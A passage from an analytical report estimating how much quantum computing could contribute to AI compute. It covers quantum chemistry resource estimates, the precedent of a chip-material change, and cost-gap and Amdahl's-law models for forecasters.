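McArdle and colleagues expected their figures to fall, and some figures for molecules have. The standard test case is FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. The larger of its two common models has 76 orbitals, which are the states available to the electrons. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reproduces an estimate by Guang Hao Low and colleagues for this model and shortens the estimated run time by about a tenth.

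The method in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer qubits. Cat qubits are superconducting devices that almost never flip between 0 and 1, so error correction only has to fix errors in the sign of an amplitude. Most of the team works at Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) assumes trapped ions instead. *Nanostructure modelling with early fault tolerant quantum computers* (Sun, Binder and colleagues, 2026) simulates electrons held in silicon by voltages on nearby gates.

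| System | Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Low and colleagues | Surface code | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Koh and colleagues | Surface code on trapped ions | 15.7 million | 1.4 days |
| FeMoco, 76 orbitals | Kroell and colleagues | Cat qubits | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
| Four electrons in silicon | Sun and colleagues | Surface code | 226,000 | 22 hours |
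| Eight electrons in silicon | Sun and colleagues | Surface code | 314,000 | 3.3 days |

The cat-qubit figure assumes a bit-flip rate of about 10⁻¹⁶. For the smaller FeMoco model, a higher rate of 10⁻¹¹ raises the total from 6,808 qubits to about 12,000, which is still very low.

Better physical qubits would help every design. In *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026), halving the physical error rate cuts the number of qubits by 34–49 per cent and the running time by 42–60 per cent. Bhardwaj and colleagues reduce the number of gates about tenfold for diamond, a solid. With the same saving, a run for McArdle and colleagues' material would still take more than a year, but solids have had much less attention than molecules, so large savings may remain.

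Sun and colleagues' silicon devices are the closest of these systems to a transistor. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers could work with fast approximate methods and run a quantum simulation as a final check before manufacturing a chip. But each device holds only a few electrons, and the devices' main uses are in sensors, solar cells and quantum computers.

The most direct link to AI chips is in lithography. An extreme-ultraviolet photon knocks electrons loose in the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and these electrons spread out and blur the pattern. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (Kharazi, Fomichev and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a quantum computer would need to model this process for one small photoresist molecule. Calculating how strongly the molecule absorbs the light takes 200 logical qubits and a circuit of 10⁹ gates,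 repeated 1,000 times. At McArdle and colleagues' rate of 10⁹ gates in 8 hours, that is 11 months on one machine. Predicting the energies of the ejected electrons, which the blur depends on, takes at least 10¹⁴ gates and 10,000 repetitions, or about 900,000 years at the same rate. The absorption calculation could help rank candidate molecules in the 2030s, but the electron-energy calculation needs much better algorithms.

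### Classical simulation and AI models

Quantum computers would join a field that already has good tools. Industry mostly uses density functional theory, a fast approximation based on electron density. AI models trained on such calculations are faster still. In 2023, Google DeepMind used one such model, GNoME, to propose about 380,000 new stable crystals. A quantum computer could supply more accurate training examples, but at 8 hours per run it would produce only about 1,100 a year.

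FeMoco was long the leading example of a molecule thought too hard for classical computers to simulate. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (January 2026), Zhai, Li and colleagues estimated its energy to about the accuracy chemists want. They realised that the hard part was choosing among many fairly simple states. There are 35 ways to arrange the spins of the metal atoms and 78,750 ways to place the electrons, so the team ranked candidates with methods that needed little computation and kept the best for more accurate ones. The final figure relies on extrapolation and has no formal error bound. Even so, Kroell and colleagues no longer treat FeMoco as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

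Koh and colleagues compared the cost of classical and quantum calculations for seven chemical systems. They assumed $0.04125 per hour for a classical processor core and $7,000 per hour for the quantum computer, which is what Amazon charges for a 36-qubit machine made by IonQ. A machine with millions of qubits would presumably be far more expensive. Even at $7,000, classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven systems. For a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals, the classical calculation costs about $13 and the quantum one about $800,000. The number of orbitals is a poor guide to difficulty, since an iron-sulphur cluster with only 36 takes far more classical work than that catalyst.

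For FeMoco, the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how the classical results are extrapolated. The case for using it would be much stronger without extrapolation, because the classical calculation would then take about 4 billion core-hours and cost $168 million, compared with about $230,000 for 33 hours of quantum computing at the assumed price.

The results also depend on the speed of the quantum computer. Koh and colleagues' trapped-ion computer would take 8.7 days for the largest ruthenium model, while Low and colleagues' design would take about a day. The faster machine would raise the break-even price for that model from at most $1,388 an hour to about $11,800 an hour.

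Classical calculations can be wrong without any obvious sign of error. Koh and colleagues found that a published energy for one model of an enzyme was at least 31.8 millihartrees too high, about 20 times the error chemists aim to stay within. The earlier program had settled on the wrong state but still passed its own convergence test. A quantum computer would be a valuable independent check in such cases, though a second classical method was enough here.

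Quantum computing is more promising for simulating processes that unfold over time. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* estimates that a quantum computer could simulate the motion of a chain of 100 interacting particles in 2 hours, compared with roughly 100 years for a leading classical method. This exponential advantage applies to simulating motion, and nobody has established a general one for calculating lowest energies. Materials problems that depend on motion are therefore better targets, although the photoresist calculation shows that they can still be far too large.

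### From a new material to a mass-produced chip

The transistor's gate insulator is an example of how long a change of material takes. By 2003 manufacturers had thinned this layer, which separates the gate from the channel below it, to 1.2 nanometres, or about five atoms of silicon dioxide. Electrons tunnelled through it, wasting power. The solution was a "high-k" material, which lets the gate's electric field through so well that the layer can be thicker. In *The High-k Solution*, Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007) describe how their team at Intel developed it, and Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) gives an outside account.

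| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 1996 | Intel begins looking for a new insulator |
| Mid-2003 | First good research transistors |
| Late 2004 | Intel commits its next generation of processors |
| January 2006 | A test memory chip with over a billion transistors works |
| January 2007 | First working processors |
| November 2007 | Processors go on sale |

For the first two years, every insulator the team tried worked poorly because charge got stuck in tiny gaps on its uneven surface. A new technique that lays down one layer of atoms at a time fixed this, but the next transistors switched too slowly. Simulation helped by showing that vibrations in the insulator were slowing the electrons and that a metal gate would screen out the vibrations. The team then had to find two suitable metals and a manufacturing sequence that didn't expose them to the usual high temperatures. Meanwhile, university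 researchers tested hundreds of combinations of materials.

Better simulation would have shortened only part of this work. It might have helped researchers identify hafnium oxide sooner, but the rough surfaces, heat damage and defect rates came from the manufacturing process.

Suppose a quantum computer identifies a promising material in 2033. On Intel's schedule, chips that use it would go on sale in 2044. If the material worked in a research transistor straight away, the stage Intel had reached in mid-2003, the chips could go on sale in late 2037. Competitors might take another year or two, as IBM and Texas Instruments expected to in 2008. AI could speed up the analysis of each experiment, but processing wafers and testing them for reliability would still take time.

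A single new material also brings a limited gain. Intel's new transistors carried 25 per cent more current at the same leakage. If that raised a chip's performance per dollar by the same amount, it would equal about seven months of recent improvement in AI chips. The new insulator was worth more than this suggests, because without it the next generation of smaller transistors would hardly have been better than the last. A comparable discovery in the 2030s could likewise extend the silicon roadmap by a few steps.

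### How AI is improving quantum computers

Google's AlphaQubit is a neural-network decoder trained on both simulated errors and data from real chips. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), it raised the factor by which errors fall with each step in code distance from 2.04 to 2.18, though the uncertainty is large enough that the gain could be due to chance. If the gain is real, a large machine would need about 16 per cent fewer physical qubits for the same reliability.

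The first AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds per cycle, far too slow for a superconducting chip that produces new results every microsecond. In *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) cut this to less than one microsecond for surface codes up to distance 11. At that distance, their fast version is nearly 60 times faster than the original, although it ran on a newer AI chip. It makes about twice as many errors as their slower version. Useful machines will probably need distances of 25 or more. The slower version handles distance 27 in under 100 microseconds, which is fast enough for atom and ion qubits but not for superconducting ones.

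Language models now design circuits too. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026), a model writes programs that generate error-tolerant circuits and keeps improving the best ones. Several matched or beat existing designs, and the strongest model tested set new records far more often than the weaker ones. Progress in general-purpose AI therefore carries over directly to circuit design. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to shorten the circuit for breaking a common form of encryption to under one billion Toffoli gates. The faster of two earlier designs that McArdle and colleagues list takes 3 billion gates.

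Evidence for new algorithms is weaker. *Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (2026) describes an AI search that found routines that outperform established human designs. But people chose the building blocks the search could use, and the routines are mostly untested on other molecules.

### Does AI help quantum computers catch up?

Faster progress in quantum computing does not necessarily narrow the gap, because AI is improving classical computing too. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found the classical 3-SAT algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. QiankunNet, which describes electrons with the type of neural network used in language models, was part of a FeMoco calculation that took 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes. In 2025 Google reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had freed up 0.7 per cent of the company's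 computing capacity through better scheduling and had proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for a future TPU.

In Koh and colleagues' figures for FeMoco, whether quantum computing is cheaper than classical depends heavily on which calculation AI improves. If AI made the quantum calculation ten times faster, the break-even price would rise to between $7,210 and $121,140 an hour, and a quantum computer costing $7,000 an hour would be cheaper than the classical calculation on every extrapolation. If AI instead made the classical calculation ten times cheaper, the break-even price would fall to between $72 and $1,211 an hour, and the same quantum computer would be more expensive on every extrapolation. If AI did both, the break-even price would stay the same.

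Quantum software is younger than classical software and probably has more room for improvement. But existing chips can run a better classical algorithm immediately, while a better quantum circuit can't be used until there is a machine large enough to run it. Until such machines are on sale, AI will probably do more to improve classical computing.

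## What have forecasters assumed about quantum computing, and how can it be modelled?

The best-known models of AI timelines treat hardware as a single price-performance trend, with no separate term for quantum computing. Writers who discuss quantum computing tend to describe it as either silicon's successor or a possible jump in available compute, but neither description fits the evidence well. A forecaster can instead estimate what share of AI work a quantum computer could take over and how fast its operations are getting cheaper. Under plausible estimates, quantum computing adds very little to AI compute over the next fifteen years.

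### Kurzweil's succession argument

The case for a successor to silicon rests on a pattern that the inventor Ray Kurzweil found in the history of computing (*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, 2001). He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Five technologies contributed in turn: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one approached its limits, another took over. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to continue the growth.

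Progress has since fallen behind his curve. Doubling every year would have raised price-performance 512-fold between 2016 and 2025, but Nvidia's AI chips improved only 37-fold. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, extrapolates from 2023 and projects that compute will be about 10 times cheaper by 2030 if growth is exponential, and about 1,000 times cheaper if growth keeps accelerating. The accelerating projection requires price-performance to rise 2.7-fold a year, or nearly 20-fold in three years. It rose 2.5-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, which is close to the exponential projection.

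Even if a sixth technology arrives, quantum computing is a poor candidate. Each of Kurzweil's five technologies did the same work as the one before it, only faster or more cheaply, whereas a quantum computer does ordinary work far more slowly. By Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 first bought a million instructions per second in about 1990. A computer at that price, running for three years, would execute about 10¹¹ instructions per dollar. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 10⁵ operations per dollar for an error-corrected quantum computer, a million times fewer. Kurzweil himself favoured three-dimensional molecular computing as the sixth technology. Stacked chips, which run existing programs, also fit his pattern better than quantum computers do.

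### A jump in available compute?

Sevilla and Moreno treat a quantum computer as a black box that makes some existing algorithms faster. They argue that it could create a "compute overhang", a supply of computing power that makes known but impractical algorithms usable. They don't expect quantum computing to produce new insights into AI, because quantum algorithms have so far sped up problems that researchers had already defined precisely. An overhang could still affect safety, because with much more compute, developers might find AI systems by brute-force search instead of designing them, and such systems would probably be harder to understand. Sevilla and Moreno leave open whether reliable quantum computers will arrive before human-level AI.

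Sevilla developed this view in a 2019 report for philanthropic funders, *Quantum Computing*, after about 80 hours of research. The report predicts that quantum computing "could unlock a significant amount of computing power for AI". Sevilla thought a quadratic speedup for general optimisation was most likely, with some chance of an exponential speedup for a narrow class of problems. Quantum simulation might also help engineers design better AI accelerators. One reason for doubt was that the brain doesn't seem to use quantum speedups, which suggests they are either hard to exploit or not very useful for general intelligence. Sevilla advised funders against paying for quantum research itself, because large companies already supported it. He recommended funding a 100-hour project on quantum timelines and regulation instead.

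The case for a jump has weakened since then. The report's minimum expectation was that Grover's algorithm would speed up almost any search that can run in parallel, but those searches are also the easiest to divide among classical processors. Sevilla has become more sceptical for this reason and because exponential speedups are hard to achieve in practice.

A quadratic speedup would also arrive gradually. If quantum and classical searches take equally long on a list of N* entries, the quantum search is √(N ÷ N*) times faster on a list of N entries. A tenfold advantage therefore requires a list 100 times longer than the break-even length, and a thousandfold advantage requires a list a million times longer than that length. An exponential speedup could produce a sudden jump, but only on problems that allow such a speedup, and nobody has found one for ordinary neural networks.

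### What AI timeline models assume

In a draft report from 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system with transformative effects. Readers call it the "biological anchors" report because it estimates the compute needed for training from biological quantities, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The compute a developer can afford is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar, and an adjustment for better algorithms.

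*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Cotra's hardware assumptions, under which FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold gain by 2100. The series also lists the ways hardware could become about 144 times more cost-effective in roughly 20 years.

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
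| Chip designs specialised for deep learning | 6 |
| Chip makers recover development costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers keep their chips for longer | 2 |
| Economies of scale and closer optimisation | 2 |

None of these is a new computing technology. The last three together make compute eight times cheaper. They depend partly on progress slowing down, because a design that stays current for longer can earn back its costs over more sales. The series mentions quantum computing only as one of several technologies, including optical computing, that the industry might adopt once they are cheaper than integrated circuits. It advises forecasters to keep checking whether any of them could become practical within a decade.

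Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has four adjustable inputs: investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute that a transformative system needs. Users who expect quantum computing to contribute would have to include it in the price-performance input. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Cotra's model as relying on relatively constant growth in effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for how well algorithms use them. A smooth curve of this kind cannot represent a sudden jump.

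Leaving quantum computing out of these models is reasonable, because their other uncertainties are much larger. Price-performance would improve 64-fold over fifteen years if it doubled every 2.5 years, but about 400-fold at the recent pace. The compute requirements in Cotra's report span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. A forecaster who extends a price trend that goes back to vacuum tubes and then adds gains from quantum computing also risks double counting, because the trend already includes the gains from several changes of technology.

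### Two conditions for quantum economic advantage

*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) offers a method for judging individual problems. A quantum computer has an "economic advantage" on a problem if solving it is feasible, which mostly means that the machine has enough logical qubits, and if the quantum algorithm finishes before a classical computer of comparable cost would. Equal cost is the right test for a buyer because a quantum computer can be worth using even if a far more expensive supercomputer would be faster.

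Each condition limits the problem size. Feasibility sets a maximum, which rises as quantum computers grow. The need to beat the classical computer sets a minimum, which falls if quantum operations speed up relative to classical ones. Economic advantage begins in the year the two limits meet, and after that the range of suitable sizes widens.

Their main example is searching a long string of text, such as DNA, for a particular sequence. They assume that quantum operations are 10,000 times slower than classical ones and that error correction slows them by another factor of 100, so a classical computer does a million operations in the time a quantum computer does one. Searching a list of N entries then takes the classical computer N operations, and takes the quantum computer as long as 10⁶ × √N classical operations.

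| Entries | Classical time | Quantum time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | Classical about 30 times faster |
| 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² | Break-even |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹³ | Quantum about 30 times faster |

One human genome has a few billion letters, so only a library of several hundred genomes would be long enough. Choi and colleagues point out that just loading the DNA into the computer takes about N steps, which would cancel the speedup unless the user ran many searches on the same data.

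Numbering 10¹² entries takes 40 logical qubits. If each needs 1,000 physical qubits, that is 40,000 physical qubits, which Choi and colleagues expected IBM to have in 2026–2027. This was much too optimistic, as IBM reached 1,121 qubits in 2023 and its machine in this year's language-model experiments has only 156. The forecast also conflicts with another in the same paper, that IBM would reach about 100,000 qubits in 2033 and 100 million in 2049. On that slower trend, IBM would reach 40,000 around 2031. The earlier date appears to come from extending IBM's planned growth for 2021–2023, about threefold a year.

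Newer error-correcting codes may make the feasibility condition easier to meet. The search would need only 12,000 physical qubits if each logical qubit required about 300, as Quantinuum estimates.

The assumed slowdown is a bigger problem for anyone forecasting AI. When Choi and colleagues compare operations per dollar and include error correction, they get a slowdown factor of 10⁸, which they use only as a pessimistic case. They also compare quantum computers with an ordinary Intel processor, which delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP per dollar. An H100, which is an AI chip, delivers about 10¹⁸, so using it instead raises the factor to 10¹², close to Gundlach and colleagues' 10¹³.

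How much this matters depends on the type of speedup. The table below gives the break-even problem size for three types. The first three rows come from Choi and colleagues, and the last row applies the same equations to the larger gap.

| Classical advantage per operation | N steps reduced to √N | n² steps reduced to n | eⁿ steps reduced to n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 18 |
| 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 23 |
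| 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ | 28 |
| 10¹³ | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 41 |

From the second row to the last, the search problem becomes a hundred trillion times larger, while the exponential problem less than doubles in size. A forecaster who is very unsure about the speed of quantum hardware can therefore still make useful forecasts about code-breaking, but not about search.

### The calculator's dates

*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool based on this method. Users can choose a company's roadmap and change the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, the gate speed and the rates of improvement. The tool also allows for classical programs that run on many processors at once. By default, it assumes that one quantum computer costs as much as 10⁸ classical processors.

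The first three columns of dates are theirs. The last two follow from their inputs, with 2025 as the starting year, and show what the search dates mean in practice.

| Roadmap | Search | Factoring | Breaking 2,048-bit RSA | Break-even list for search | Time to search it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 4 × 10²⁴ entries | 5 months |
| IonQ | 2030 | 2029 | 2033 | 10³² entries | 12 million years |
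| QuEra | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2 × 10²⁶ entries | 10 years |

The 2030 date in the IonQ row is correct by the tool's definition but has no practical meaning. An ion-trap gate takes 600 microseconds, and error correction multiplies that by 100, so each step takes 0.06 seconds. Even after five years of assumed improvement, the quantum computer overtakes 10⁸ classical processors only after about 10¹⁶ steps. The tool still counts the problem as feasible, because numbering the entries of a list that takes this many steps to search needs only about 106 logical qubits. Mejia and colleagues warn that their dates mark the first advantage at any problem size, which may not be a useful size.

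They also call the companies' roadmaps overly optimistic, especially QuEra's. QuEra's date for a quantum advantage in search has passed and its date for one in factoring is about to pass, but no company has built a machine with either advantage.

To test how robust the dates are, Mejia and colleagues changed one input at a time for two fixed problems, breaking 2,048-bit RSA and searching 10²⁰ entries (roughly the number of hashes a large future Bitcoin mine could compute in a second). The RSA dates were fairly stable and depended mostly on the number of logical qubits, while the search dates depended heavily on speed.

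The formula behind the tool explains the difference. With the inputs for IBM, the classical advantage has to shrink about 500-fold before a quantum computer can beat a classical one at 10²⁰ entries. Mejia and colleagues assume that quantum computers gain 10 per cent a year in relative speed and another 10 per cent in relative cost, which puts the crossover at about 2054. If the starting gap were ten times larger, the date would be 11 years later. For RSA, they assume that qubit counts double every year and that the number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit falls by 23 per cent a year, so a tenfold error in that number would move the date by only about 2.4 years.

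### How much would a partial speedup add?

The framework covers one problem at a time, while an AI developer runs a mixture of tasks. Suppose a quantum computer could take over a share f of the work and do it s times as cheaply. The rest of the work costs as much as before, so the total gain is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If f is 5 per cent and s is unlimited, that part of the work takes no time and the other 95 per cent takes as long as before. The overall gain is 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05×. AI chips improve by that much in about seven weeks at the recent rate of 1.49× a year.

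| Share of work (f) | Gain if s = 10 | Gain if s is unlimited | Equivalent chip progress, s unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 1.01× | 9 days |
| 5% | 1.05× | 1.05× | 7 weeks |
| 20% | 1.22× | 1.25× | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 21 months |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× | 5.8 years |

The share of the work that a quantum computer can take over matters far more than how much it speeds up that work. If the share is 5 per cent, an unlimited speedup is hardly better than a tenfold one. To raise total computing power tenfold, a quantum computer would have to take over at least 90 per cent of the work, including the matrix multiplications that make up most of training.

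For now, the evidence supports a share close to zero, so five per cent is a generous assumption. The more promising candidates, such as clustering documents, are a small part of the total and need QRAM.

The formula holds the mix of work fixed, so its estimates could be too pessimistic. If one kind of calculation took almost no time, developers would do more of it and might design new AI systems around it. Graphics chips had this effect on neural networks. A forecaster who thinks this likely should use a larger f, but should also be able to say which calculation would speed up.

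The formula also shows why the indirect route deserves attention. A new transistor material that made every chip 25 per cent more cost-effective would apply to all of the work, so f would be 100 per cent, s would be 1.25 and the overall gain would be 1.25×. A quantum computer that did 5 per cent of the work at no cost would provide a much smaller gain.

### When would the cost gap close?

A larger share would become possible if quantum operations became as cheap as classical ones. Starting from a gap of G, the number of years this takes is

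ln G ÷ ln(q ÷ c),

where q is the factor by which quantum operations per dollar grow each year and c is the same factor for AI chips. If q is smaller than c, the gap widens and never closes. The table gives the number of years for the central estimate of the gap, 10¹³, and for both ends of its range.

| Quantum cost per operation | AI chips | G = 10¹² | G = 10¹³ | G = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
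| Halves every year | Improve 1.49× a year | 94 | 102 | 125 |
| Halves every year | Improve 1.2× a year | 54 | 59 | 72 |
| Halves every year | Stop improving | 40 | 43 | 53 |
| Falls tenfold every year | Improve 1.49× a year | 15 | 16 | 19 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has a reliable record of what error-corrected operations cost. Halving the cost every year would match the fastest pace in Kurzweil's data, and cutting it tenfold every year for 16 years would far exceed that pace. But early progress can be unusually fast, because the first machines are scarce and expensive for reasons that mass production could remove. The growth rates affect the wait more than the starting gap does. Making the gap ten thousand times larger, from 10¹² to 10¹⁶, adds about a third to the wait, while cutting costs tenfold instead of twofold each year shortens it by more than 80 per cent.

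The table describes parity per operation, but an algorithm that needs fewer steps would break even sooner. For matrices as wide as those in Llama 3, the remaining gap is a factor of about 600 million. If quantum costs halved every year and chips kept improving at the recent rate, that gap would close in 69 years instead of 102. An exponential speedup could make parity per operation unnecessary.

Cheaper operations would not shorten a single long calculation, however, so a forecast has to track cost and speed separately.

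### Observations that should change a forecast

A few measurable developments would justify giving quantum computing a larger role. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen so that crossing one would change a result in the calculations above.

| What to watch | Position now | Threshold | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-corrected operations per dollar | About 10⁵, by a rough estimate | Tenfold growth a year for three years | Parity in the 2040s becomes plausible |
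| Logical clock speed | About 6,000 Toffoli gates a second, projected | 600,000 a second | Some quadratic speedups pay off within about a month |
| Algorithms for neural networks | No practical speedup | A fourth-power speedup on at least 5% of AI work, including loading and readout | That share of work enters the formula |
| Quantum-readable memory | 8 bits, fidelity about 0.6 | 1,000 entries, fidelity above 0.99, no discarded runs | Proposals that need QRAM become more credible |
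| Complete machines | No large error-corrected calculation | 200 logical qubits running 100 million gates by the end of 2029 | Gains from new materials could come earlier |
| Developers' spending | Research projects | 1% of a leading developer's compute budget, for routine work | Direct evidence that f is above zero |
| AI chip price-performance | 1.49× a year | Below 1.2× a year for three years | Lower forecasts for all AI compute |

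The speedup a quantum algorithm needs depends on the cost gap. At 10⁴ operations a second, a quantum computer performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations in a month. If each call to a subroutine takes a million operations, it can make 26,000 calls. To offset a gap of 10¹³, the classical algorithm would have to need 10¹³ times as many calls, which is 26,000 raised to almost the fourth power. A quadratic speedup falls short by a factor of nearly 400 million. Faster hardware or simpler subroutines would lower the requirement.

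AI developers' spending on quantum computing may be the most informative sign, because developers know their own workloads better than outsiders do. One per cent of Anthropic's current compute budget would be about $400 million a year. Research partnerships and publicity projects should not count towards this spending.

The threshold for complete machines is IBM's target for Starling. Meeting it would show that at least one roadmap is realistic, but it would be little evidence that quantum computers will help with neural networks, because a machine of that size could not speed up their main calculations. If no company comes within a factor of ten of the target by the end of 2029, forecasters should push back their dates for quantum chemistry as well.

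A slowdown in AI chips is the easiest of these signs to misread, because it would make quantum computers relatively more attractive. But even if chips improved by only 1.2× a year and quantum costs halved annually, the cost gap would take about 59 years to close. For most of that time, the main effect of the slowdown would be less compute. New records for the number of physical qubits, or for sampling tasks that no supercomputer can match, should change a forecast of AI compute very little, since neither measures the cost of a reliable operation.
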